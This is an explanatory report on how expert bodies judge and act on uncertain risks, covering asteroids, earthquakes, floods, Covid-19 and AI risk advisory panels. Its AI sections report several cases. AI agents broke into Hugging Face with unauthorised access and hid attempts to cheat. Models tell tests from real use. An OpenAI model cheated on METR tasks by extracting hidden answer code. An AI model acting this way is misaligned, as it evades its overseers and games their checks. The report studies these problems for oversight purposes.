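When an asteroid is heading for a near miss, astronomers should usually expect its estimated chance of hitting Earth to rise and then suddenly fall. Suppose, for simplicity, that they know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, and that Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on that line. The chance of a hit is about 1.3 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance drops almost to zero.

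This also limits how often an asteroid should reach the next trigger. If forecasts are well calibrated, no more than 13 per cent of asteroids given a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting Earth should ever reach 10 per cent. If more did, and a tenth of those hit, more than 1.3 per cent of the original group would hit, so the first estimate would have been too low.

SMPAG met on 31 January and again on 5 February, when the estimated chance of impact was 1.6 per cent. The asteroid might have been smaller or larger than SMPAG's 50-metre mission threshold. SMPAG judged it too early to recommend a mission and promised to reconsider by late April or early May, or sooner if the threat grew. It chose that date because the asteroid would soon be too faint to see, and astronomers would learn little more until 2028. IAWN had also decided in advance to send another notice if the chance of impact rose above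 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when observations ended. A measurement in March 2025 put the asteroid at about 60 metres across, so the mission threshold would have applied if the danger had lasted.

IAWN (2025) later reviewed how people had handled the case. The discovery came during the Christmas holidays, and some observers were unsure whether to publish the path of possible impacts. When American and European calculations differed, the agencies reconciled them before announcing a figure. At the same meeting, someone asked whether 2026 would have been too late to stop an asteroid due in 2032. SMPAG's chair, Detlef Koschny, answered that it would have been extremely challenging but not necessarily too late.

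The asteroid plan defines the triggers for action much more clearly than who would fund and authorize it. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), the thresholds were complete by October 2025, but the plan of action for a credible threat was still a draft. An asteroid heading for Earth would therefore trigger planning quickly, but governments would then have to agree on who should launch a mission and pay for it.

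### The Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough is a fault that runs for 800 kilometres under the sea off southern Japan. Its great earthquakes sometimes come in pairs. Two struck about 32 hours apart in 1854, and another two came in 1944 and 1946. The government estimates that the worst earthquake there could kill up to 298,000 people, many of them in a tsunami that would reach some towns within minutes. Seismologists can't predict such an earthquake, but a first one makes a second more likely. Since 2019, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) has had a procedure for telling the public about this increased risk.

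Under Japan's alert system for Nankai Trough earthquakes, a panel of experts meets after an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more in the monitored area, or after unusual slow slipping along the fault (Hirata, *はじめて発表された南海トラフ地震臨時情報*). A magnitude of at least 7 but below 8 leads to an advisory, according to *On the alert issued on 8 August 2024* (2024). After a magnitude of 8 or more on the fault itself, the government issues a stronger warning and asks people who could not escape a tsunami in time to leave for a week.

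A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck at 4.42 p.m. on 8 August 2024. According to Morikubo's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報の発表を踏まえた政府の対応等について*, JMA announced an investigation at 5 p.m., the panel met at 5.30 and the advisory went out at 7.15. The rules had already set the advisory period at one week, and the government ended its call for special caution at 5 p.m. on 15 August.

Naoshi Hirata, who chairs the panel, put the chance of a larger earthquake in the following week at about one in several hundred, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*. A later official estimate, reported by Science Japan, puts the chance over 30 years at 60 to 90 per cent or more. If the risk were the same every week, that would be about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 700 per week. The advisory therefore described a risk perhaps a few times higher than usual. Some seismologists thought even this overstated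 the risk, and Temblor's *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning* argued that the first earthquake was probably too far from the most dangerous part of the fault to raise it by much.

The government asked residents only to check their evacuation routes and supplies, stay alert for a week and otherwise carry on as normal. Local governments mostly took a similar approach. *南海トラフ地震臨時情報を受けての防災対応に関するアンケート結果* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2024), a survey of 571 municipalities, found that 463 made sure they could reach their staff and 311 checked their stockpiles, but only 30 opened shelters and five issued evacuation notices.

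Some people went further. The prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia, shoppers bought up rice, and holidaymakers stayed away during one of the busiest weeks of the year, but no great earthquake came. The Star's *Thousands cancel trips in Japan after megaquake alert* (2024) reported that at least 9,400 people cancelled hotel bookings in western Kochi, one of the areas most at risk, at a cost of about 140 million yen (roughly a million dollars).

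Whether this was worth it depends on how many lives the advisory would have saved, which nobody knows. If a great earthquake had a 1 in 300 chance of striking that week, and better preparation would save 1 in 100 of the 298,000 people at risk, the advisory would save about ten lives on average. That estimate is high, because 298,000 is a worst case and some people would have been ready anyway. But saving even one life on average would justify a few million dollars of cancelled holidays by the safety standards most rich countries use.

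The larger failure was that few officials understood the procedure beforehand. More than 80 per cent of municipalities had heard of it, but only about a fifth said they knew it well. The government now plans a joint press conference of the Cabinet Office and JMA as soon as it issues an advisory. Its new guidance, Cabinet Office of Japan's *『南海トラフ地震臨時情報防災対応ガイドライン』の改訂* (2025), asks businesses and local governments to balance safety against keeping the economy running. Each hotel and railway must therefore decide for itself what to do, which may be sensible because their costs differ, but it leaves the action to be taken as the least definite part of the plan.

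Northern Japan has had a similar scheme since December 2022. In 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake preceded the magnitude 9 earthquake there by two days. JMA first used the scheme in December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori. The Japan News' *Govt Issues Subsequent Earthquake Advisory Following M7.5 Earthquake Off Aomori Prefecture* (2025) puts the probability of a larger earthquake following at about 1 per cent, based on records from around the world. Residents of 182 municipalities were to keep an emergency bag at hand and be ready to leave at night. JMA issued a second advisory on 20 April 2026, and AP's *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026) again reported a 1 per cent chance, compared with 0.1 per cent in normal times.

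No great earthquake followed the December advisory. If such an advisory were issued once a year, and each had a 1 per cent chance of being followed by a great earthquake, one would be followed by such an earthquake once a century on average. People may well keep an emergency bag by the door for one week a year, but they would not evacuate every year.

### Aid that arrives before the flood

Aid agencies usually raise money after a disaster, by which time families have already sold their animals or stopped eating properly. In Bangladesh in 2020, the UN's emergency fund tried paying before the disaster. It set aside $5.2 million for three agencies in advance and used two triggers for floods on the Jamuna river. The agencies would get ready if a forecast made ten days ahead gave a more than 50% chance of a severe flood, and the fund would release the aid based on a shorter-range forecast from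 the national flood centre. Forecasts met the first trigger on 4 July and the second on 11 July.

The World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka (about $53) to the mobile phones of 23,434 households. For *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Pople, Hill and colleagues interviewed recipients and similar households that had received nothing. Recipients were 36 per cent less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were also eating better, had lost fewer assets and had taken on less of the most expensive debt.

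This is among the best evidence on forecast-based aid, but the recipients were not chosen at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison is also between early payments and no payments, so it shows that the payments helped, but not how much of the benefit came from paying before the flood.

A false alarm would have been less wasteful under this scheme than under most others. If the river had stayed low, the agency would have given about $1.2 million to poor families, who would still have found a use for it. Governments can safely set a low trigger when the action, unlike laying sandbags or cancelling holidays, does some good even if the danger never arrives.

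### The UK's worst case was influenza

Covid-19 was a much harder test, because the effective actions were expensive and infections could double in a few days. Britain had ranked a pandemic among its most serious risks for years and had a plan for one.

British planning starts from a reasonable worst case. The department responsible for each risk chooses it with the help of experts, and officials then use it to work out how many hospital beds or mortuary places they might need. For pandemic flu, planners looked at the pandemics of the twentieth century and assumed that half the population could fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people could die. In a country of 66 million, that is

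66 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 825,000 deaths.

The government treated new infectious diseases as a separate risk, and its 2017 National Risk Register forecast that an outbreak of one would make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Planners were thinking of SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that had spread mostly in hospitals and that doctors had contained. Nobody had written a scenario for a coronavirus that spread as easily as flu. Covid-19 has since killed more than 230,000 people in the UK.

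The 2011 flu strategy had triggers, such as evidence of sustained spread within the country, which would move the response from detecting cases to treating them. But the strategy assumed that nobody could stop a flu virus from spreading, so its actions were ways of coping, such as handing out antiviral drugs and ordering a vaccine. The antivirals didn't work on a coronavirus, and the government had no detailed plan for mass testing, closing schools for months or telling everyone to stay at home.

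### What SAGE advised from January to March 2020

SAGE first met about the new virus on 22 January, as a precaution. In February its modellers warned that isolating cases and tracing their contacts might not contain the virus outside China. By 27 February SAGE had a reasonable worst case in which 80 per cent of the population caught the virus and 1 per cent of those infected died, or about 530,000 people. The warning was clear and conditional, but the government had not decided what it would do if the condition was met.

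On 5 March SAGE supported asking people with symptoms, and then their households, to isolate within the next week or two, and shielding older people about two weeks later. On 10 March it thought the UK had 5,000 to 10,000 cases and was four to five weeks behind Italy. Judging by deaths, the gap was nearer two weeks. On 13 March SAGE acknowledged that its data were five to seven days old and that there were more cases than it had expected. The minutes also record a unanimous view that completely suppressing the virus would cause a second peak later. On 16 March SAGE advised additional social distancing "as soon as possible". Boris Johnson, the prime minister, asked people that day to avoid unnecessary contact, and he ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

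SAGE had been assuming that cases doubled every five or six days, when they were doubling about every three. An error of that size greatly changes when a government should act. Suppose hospitals have 4,000 intensive care beds, and the number of patients keeps rising for three weeks after restrictions begin, because people who are already infected take time to become seriously ill. If the number doubles every six days, it will grow about elevenfold in those three weeks, so the government must act when there are about 350 patients. If it doubles every three days, it will grow 128-fold, so the government must act when there are 31. In both cases, the government must act weeks before the wards look busy.

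### What the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

In its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (July 2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2011 strategy was outdated and inflexible. The government had never properly tested it and abandoned it soon after the pandemic began. The inquiry criticised planners for relying on a single worst-case scenario for each kind of risk and for planning how to cope with its effects but not how to prevent them. It recommended planning for a range of scenarios and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

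The report also criticised ministers for hearing too narrow a range of scientific opinion and not challenging it enough. It found that advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views and often fell into groupthink. The health department had been responsible, although a pandemic would affect schools, borders and the whole economy. Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, to lead in future emergencies of that size, which would in effect make it clearer who decides.

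The second report, *Core decision-making and political governance* (2025), called the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 a lost month. Hallett found that all four UK governments failed to appreciate the threat, partly because officials had assured them that the country was well prepared. Johnson should have seen sooner that the emergency needed his leadership, and he did not chair a COBR meeting on the virus until 2 March. The report described a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of his government.

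Hallett was kinder to SAGE, crediting it with high-quality advice at great speed. But ministers had never told SAGE clearly what they were trying to achieve, so the scientists could not say which measures would achieve it. Hallett did criticise one idea that had influenced the timing of restrictions, that people would soon tire of them and so should not face them too early. She found no basis for it in behavioural science.

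She accepted that by 23 March the government had no real alternative to a lockdown. If it had brought in strict measures before 16 March, though, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. The report cites modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, nearly half the total for the first wave. The exact figure is uncertain, because many people had already begun to stay at home and the modellers had to guess how they would have responded to an earlier order. It is much more certain that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths, because at that rate of growth each week of delay multiplies infections about fivefold.

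### The advisers' replies

Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told MPs in July 2020 that SAGE had recommended introducing the remaining measures as soon as possible once its modellers realised how fast cases were doubling. By his account, it was for ministers to decide when to act. He later told the Inquiry that the lockdown should have started about a week earlier, and that in a pandemic a government has to go sooner, harder and more broadly than it would like.

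Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also agreed that with hindsight the first lockdown was a little late. He said he had worried about the harm it would do, especially to poor and isolated people, and that somebody had to put that side of the case. This is a fair point, because a trigger based only on infections would have left out these harms, and SAGE had few economists to estimate them.

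In response to the criticism of planning, Whitty told the Inquiry in 2023 that, between emergencies, it would have been very surprising for a scientific committee to propose something as drastic as a lockdown unless a senior politician had asked for it. Southwood's working party on BSE had reasoned similarly when it left out a wider ban on offal. In both cases the scientists waited to be asked, but politicians did not know they needed to ask. Governments could solve this by giving advisers a standing instruction to include extreme options and their costs, without obliging anyone to use those options.

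John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who took part in SAGE, told the BBC in June 2020 that he wished the UK had locked down earlier. But he said the poor data in early March would have made it "very hard to pull the trigger at that point".

Nobody had agreed on a trigger for action, and designing one would have been difficult. Sustained spread inside the UK would not have been enough by itself, because the mild flu of 2009 would also have met that condition, and schools would have closed for little reason. A better trigger would have combined spread with severity, for example sustained transmission of a virus that kills at least 1 in 200 of the people it infects. By 27 February 2020, SAGE had an estimate that the virus killed 1 per cent of those infected, and on 2 March its modellers judged that sustained transmission in the UK was highly likely. Both conditions would have been met three weeks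 before the lockdown. That trigger benefits from hindsight, and a prime minister might still have refused to act on it. Cheaper steps, such as buying testing capacity and counting hospital patients who had no link to travel, needed a much lower trigger. If officials had taken those steps in January, SAGE would have had better data in March.

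## Which bodies advise governments on AI risk, and what can they say?

SAGE advised one government, which had the power to close schools, but much of the advice on AI goes to many governments at once, few of which could inspect a leading model. Five advisory bodies matter most.

| Body | Who serves | Access to models | Pace | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Mostly published evidence | Yearly report, with briefs in between | Describes risks but may not prescribe policy |
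| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts under one chair | Mostly published evidence | Yearly report, with short updates | Describes risks but recommends no policy |
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts appointed by the European Commission | Can ask the Commission to obtain information | Whenever it sees a danger | Can send the regulator a formal alert |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | Tests models by agreement with companies | Often around a model's release | Advises ministers and publishes results |
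| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government staff | Tests models by agreement with companies | Often around a model's release | Advises agencies and develops voluntary standards |

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the idea to an earlier advisory body, which spent nearly a year studying international discussions of AI and concluded that they lacked a factual basis. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 members for three years. The United States voted against, although two of the members are American, the most any country has.

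The earlier body could recommend policies, and one of its recommendations was to create the panel. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, much like the IPCC's, and must leave out military uses of AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the panel's members at their first meeting in March that their predecessors' work was policy-oriented and theirs was scientific, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

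The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after that meeting, and plans a full one for 2027. The preliminary report covers both the benefits of AI, such as earlier detection of breast cancer, and its dangers. Its gravest warning is that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

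That warning comes with no condition, probability or time period. "May" could mean a chance of one in a million or nine in ten, and the executive summary gives no figure. The summary does contain a conditional forecast. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the panel writes, AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision, will soon do work that takes a programmer days or weeks. This forecast covers only what AI will be able to do, so a minister would still have to work out what harm might follow.

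Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said at the launch that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The British experts on BSE similarly wrote in 1990 that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee that beef was safe. Such statements are a useful reply to a minister who claims certainty, but he can't judge from them how worried to be, because nobody could give that guarantee about a small risk either.

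### A brief on a real incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN panel published its first thematic brief about this incident on 21 September. According to the summary in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool not designed for that purpose. They gained unauthorised access to the internet and to administrators' accounts, and hid their attempts to cheat on the test.

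According to the brief, this worried the panel more than an ordinary error would because making the system more competent may not fix it. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge usually improves with competence. But if its goal conflicts with its user's, greater competence can make things worse, because the system gets better at reaching that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that several layers of protection failed at once: network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response.

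Bengio named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three, he said, had now come together in a real system. They resemble the first branches of a volcanologist's event tree. The later branches would lead from a break-in that people stopped to one that they could not stop. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control. This avoids the mistake British ministers made with BSE, when they took a lack of proof for reassurance. But it gives governments no estimate for the later branches, and how much they should spend on protection depends on those branches.

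### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower than the UN panel: it covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it too. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide its content. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

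A yearly report proved too slow for the subject, so short "key updates" were added between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, a month later, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

On loss of control, the 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because it would be so severe. That phrase resembles a probabilistic warning, but it has no number or period, so it is neither probabilistic nor conditional. The passage shows that the experts disagree, which a single agreed adjective would have hidden. But readers can't tell whether "implausible" meant 5 per cent or one in a million, and an official who would fund precautions at 1 per cent would need to know. The 2026 edition added that current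 systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant ways.

Bengio was more specific at a session on the report on 20 February 2026. He said the main new risk was agents that work for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face, which began about three months later, involved all of these. This shows that scientists understood the mechanism in time to prepare, but an official in the audience would still have had to guess how soon such agents might cause trouble and what to do first. One success also doesn't establish how good the forecasts are in general, since the report describes many risks and some may never happen.

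### The EU panel and its alerts

The European Commission's scientific panel is the only one of the five with a formal procedure for raising an alarm. It advises national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists the panel's subjects as general-purpose models, systemic risks, the classification and evaluation of models, and cross-border market surveillance. The panel's 60 members serve for two years in a personal capacity, with at most three from any country, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

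Articles 90 to 93 of the Act set out how what it calls a qualified alert works:

1. The panel must have reason to suspect one of two things. Either a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or it is powerful enough for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk.
2. If the panel needs information to do its work, it can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer. The Commission decides whether the demand is necessary and proportionate.
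3. The panel sends the AI Office a reasoned alert, which names a contact at the company and describes the facts and the grounds for suspicion.
4. The Commission informs the European AI Board, where the member states sit, and may then investigate. It can request documents or evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to the source code, and it may appoint members of the panel to help.
5. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

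The standard of evidence rises from a reason to suspect to a substantiated concern as the action moves from investigation to recall. This is sensible because an investigation costs much less than a recall. The mayor in the river town likewise telephoned the ambulance drivers at three metres but waited until four to move the patients.

The fourth step is the weak point because the Commission may investigate but does not have to, and Article 90 sets no deadline for its answer. An alert therefore brings a danger to the attention of a body with the power to act, but doesn't trigger a prepared plan. An alert also has to concern a particular model, so it is better suited to a model that helps people make weapons than to a slow change across the whole industry. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so it is less clear that an alert could address a break-in during a company's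 own tests.

Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert, so the lack of press reports is weak evidence that the panel has never sent one.

### The British and American testers

The panels mostly read other people's findings, while the staff of the British and American institutes test models themselves. The UK government launched its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also began as an AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on national security and American competitiveness.

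Neither is a regulator, and both need a company's consent to test a model before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reported that US officials were also negotiating for early access to models from Google, xAI and Microsoft. This access gives testers better information than any panel has, but a company that dislikes their findings could give them less access next time. That would do the company some harm, since customers and politicians might ask what it was hiding.

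A test usually produces a number that applies under specific conditions. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions, which testers had planted to divert them, as agents built on leading American models. An agency about to let such an agent read its email can use that result directly. To estimate the chance of harm, it would also need to know how often attackers will try, which a laboratory test can't measure.

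Because both institutes are part of a government, they can tell officials in private what they would do. The public sees only the results the institutes choose to publish, so it cannot easily judge whether a minister ignored their advice.

### What a mandate does and does not explain

The UN panel may not prescribe policy, so it does not tell governments which precaution to take. That rule does not explain why the panel would omit a probability, since the IPCC and SAGE also leave policy to governments and still report likelihoods.

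A panel may have other reasons to avoid numbers. Forty experts from different disciplines might find it easier to agree on the word "may" than on a percentage, and critics would attack any figure that rested on judgment. For a technology this new, the panel would do better to give a probability and say that its confidence is low, as British intelligence analysts do, than to leave the probability out, as the IPCC usually does in such cases.

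Nor does the rule forbid listing preparations as options. The following warning is invented, and so are its figures, but a panel with the UN's mandate could have issued something like it in the spring of 2026:

> If a company tests agents that can attack computer networks, and the test machines have any route to the internet, the agents could break into other organisations' systems. Our members separately estimated the chance of this happening somewhere in the next six months. Their estimates range from 5 to 50 per cent, with a median of 20. We have low confidence in these figures. We will raise them if any agent escapes from a test environment, and will review them on 1 September. Companies could disconnect the machines from the internet completely, which would make some tests impossible, or have staff approve each connection, which would slow testing.

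A government could act on this warning before the experts agree. Asking companies how they isolate their test machines costs almost nothing, so it would be worth doing even at a probability of 5 per cent.

Individual members already go further than their joint reports. When the brief came out, Qinghua Lu, an Australian member of the UN panel, said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones" for both the AI and the system around it. She also pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where people learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection. Her advice is general, but it is still a recommendation, so readers need to notice whether it comes from one member or from all 40.

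### Proposals for a better design

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The paper expressed doubt that one institution could be both broadly legitimate and scientifically quick. It suggested that the UN lead a wide-ranging assessment backed by many states, and that independent scientists continue a separate report on the risks of advanced AI. Governments now have roughly this arrangement, though the UN panel has been faster than a typical UN process.

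Having two reports should also give some protection against error, because one group may catch what the other misses. Bengio's role in both weakens that protection. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's panel. When the three bodies agree, a government should not count their agreement as three separate opinions.

Critics of the UN panel have focused on whether it is independent. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. The panel's report also contains no declarations of members' interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September, Ahmed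 (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Banning panel members from having any ties to the industry would exclude many of the people who understand the most capable models. Requiring members to disclose each tie would exclude far fewer of them, and might spare the panel the suspicion that the WHO attracted in 2009 by keeping its advisers' names secret.

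Tucker and colleagues also object that the report presents a broad consensus when its mandate asks for disagreements as well. The panel's only allowance for disagreement is that no member has to endorse every point. The panel also warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but it relies on developers' evidence for many of its claims about what AI can do. Publishing members' separate estimates would answer the objection about consensus. Relying less on developers' evidence is harder, because the panel has no models of its own to test.

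### Government approval and speed

Governments may disregard a scientific panel that ignores their views, but they cannot easily reject the IPCC's summary after approving it line by line. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies lose authority if they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

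In July, Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether states would filter the UN panel's findings in the same way. States choose the panel's members, but the members decide the wording of the findings, and the panel announced in September that these are "not subject to UN review or approval".

The trend in software tasks gives a rough idea of how outdated a report could become while awaiting government approval. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows three- to eightfold in the year between two annual reports. If governments took another six months to negotiate a summary, it would roughly double or triple before anyone could read the result. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, it would grow more than a thousandfold. Nobody should assume the trend will last that long, but such a report would still describe obsolete systems. The brief on Hugging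 Face took about two months, in which the same trend implies growth of 20 to 40 per cent.

The drawback of this speed is that no government has committed itself to the panel's findings. This matters most for the United States, which voted against appointing the members and, by the panel's figures, has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

As a compromise, scientists could publish urgent briefs without government approval, while governments would approve a short summary of the main report every two or three years. Governments could also agree in advance on the questions and publication dates, which would give them some influence without letting them edit the answers.

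In November 2026 Guterres asked states to develop a common framework for managing AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Governments will next discuss the panel's work in New York in May 2027. They could agree there on which findings would require them to meet within days, just as space agencies already start work when the chance of an asteroid impact is high enough.

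## How can an AI risk body judge dangers for which there are few data?

Within weeks of discovering the asteroid 2024 YR4, astronomers could estimate its chance of hitting Earth because they had measured its position and knew the laws that govern its path. A panel on AI risk has no such laws, no past catastrophes to count and few measurements of its own.

### What is missing

People have used general-purpose AI widely since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in those four years it has caused no catastrophe of the kind the UN panel warns about. But four years without such a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 53 per cent, by the same formula that gives 3/*n* for longer records. Even that estimate relies too heavily on the record, because the models of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not. One of the gravest dangers is a pandemic that somebody starts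 deliberately. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that scientists poorly understand the size of the risk.

Developers hold most of the data that do exist. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 inside the AI company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the main benchmark gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR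 had found most informative, so readers cannot easily judge which analysis is best. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speedup could help other companies go faster.

The exact size of the speedup from AI matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup below that threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just below two and calling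 a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anyone who relied on the public version would have thought the speedup was safely below two, when Anthropic was not certain that it was.

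Tests could fill some of these gaps, but they become less informative over time. The UN panel reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent, so the test can barely distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Answers also leak into the text that developers use for training, which can inflate scores. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote new problems to match a well-known set of school arithmetic questions. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, though the best models did about as well as on the original set.

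Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, showed them transcripts of both kinds. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. This makes a good result on a safety test hard to interpret, because a dangerous model may behave safely only when it recognises a test. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model always passes. A pass reduces the chance of danger to about 1 per cent if a dangerous model would pass one time in ten, but only to about 8 per cent if it recognises the test and would pass eight times in ten.

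Reports also go out of date quickly. The benchmark figures in the UN panel's July report stop in the spring of 2026. On one benchmark, a 2,500-question exam designed to be hard for AI, the top score had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months, or more than two points a month.

Forecasts can go out of date even faster. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, measured by the time a person would take. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, probably manages between 15 and 40 minutes. An advisory body that adopted the forecast in May would have found by autumn that it was years too slow.

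Scarce data leave governments with what the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Trends in what AI can do

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models a set of software tasks that people have also done, and records how long the people took. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

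1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 10 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of the tasks that take a person 2.5 hours and 20 per cent of those that take 40. METR at first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, but its later figures for models since 2023 imply a doubling about every four.

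In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended on how METR counted attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
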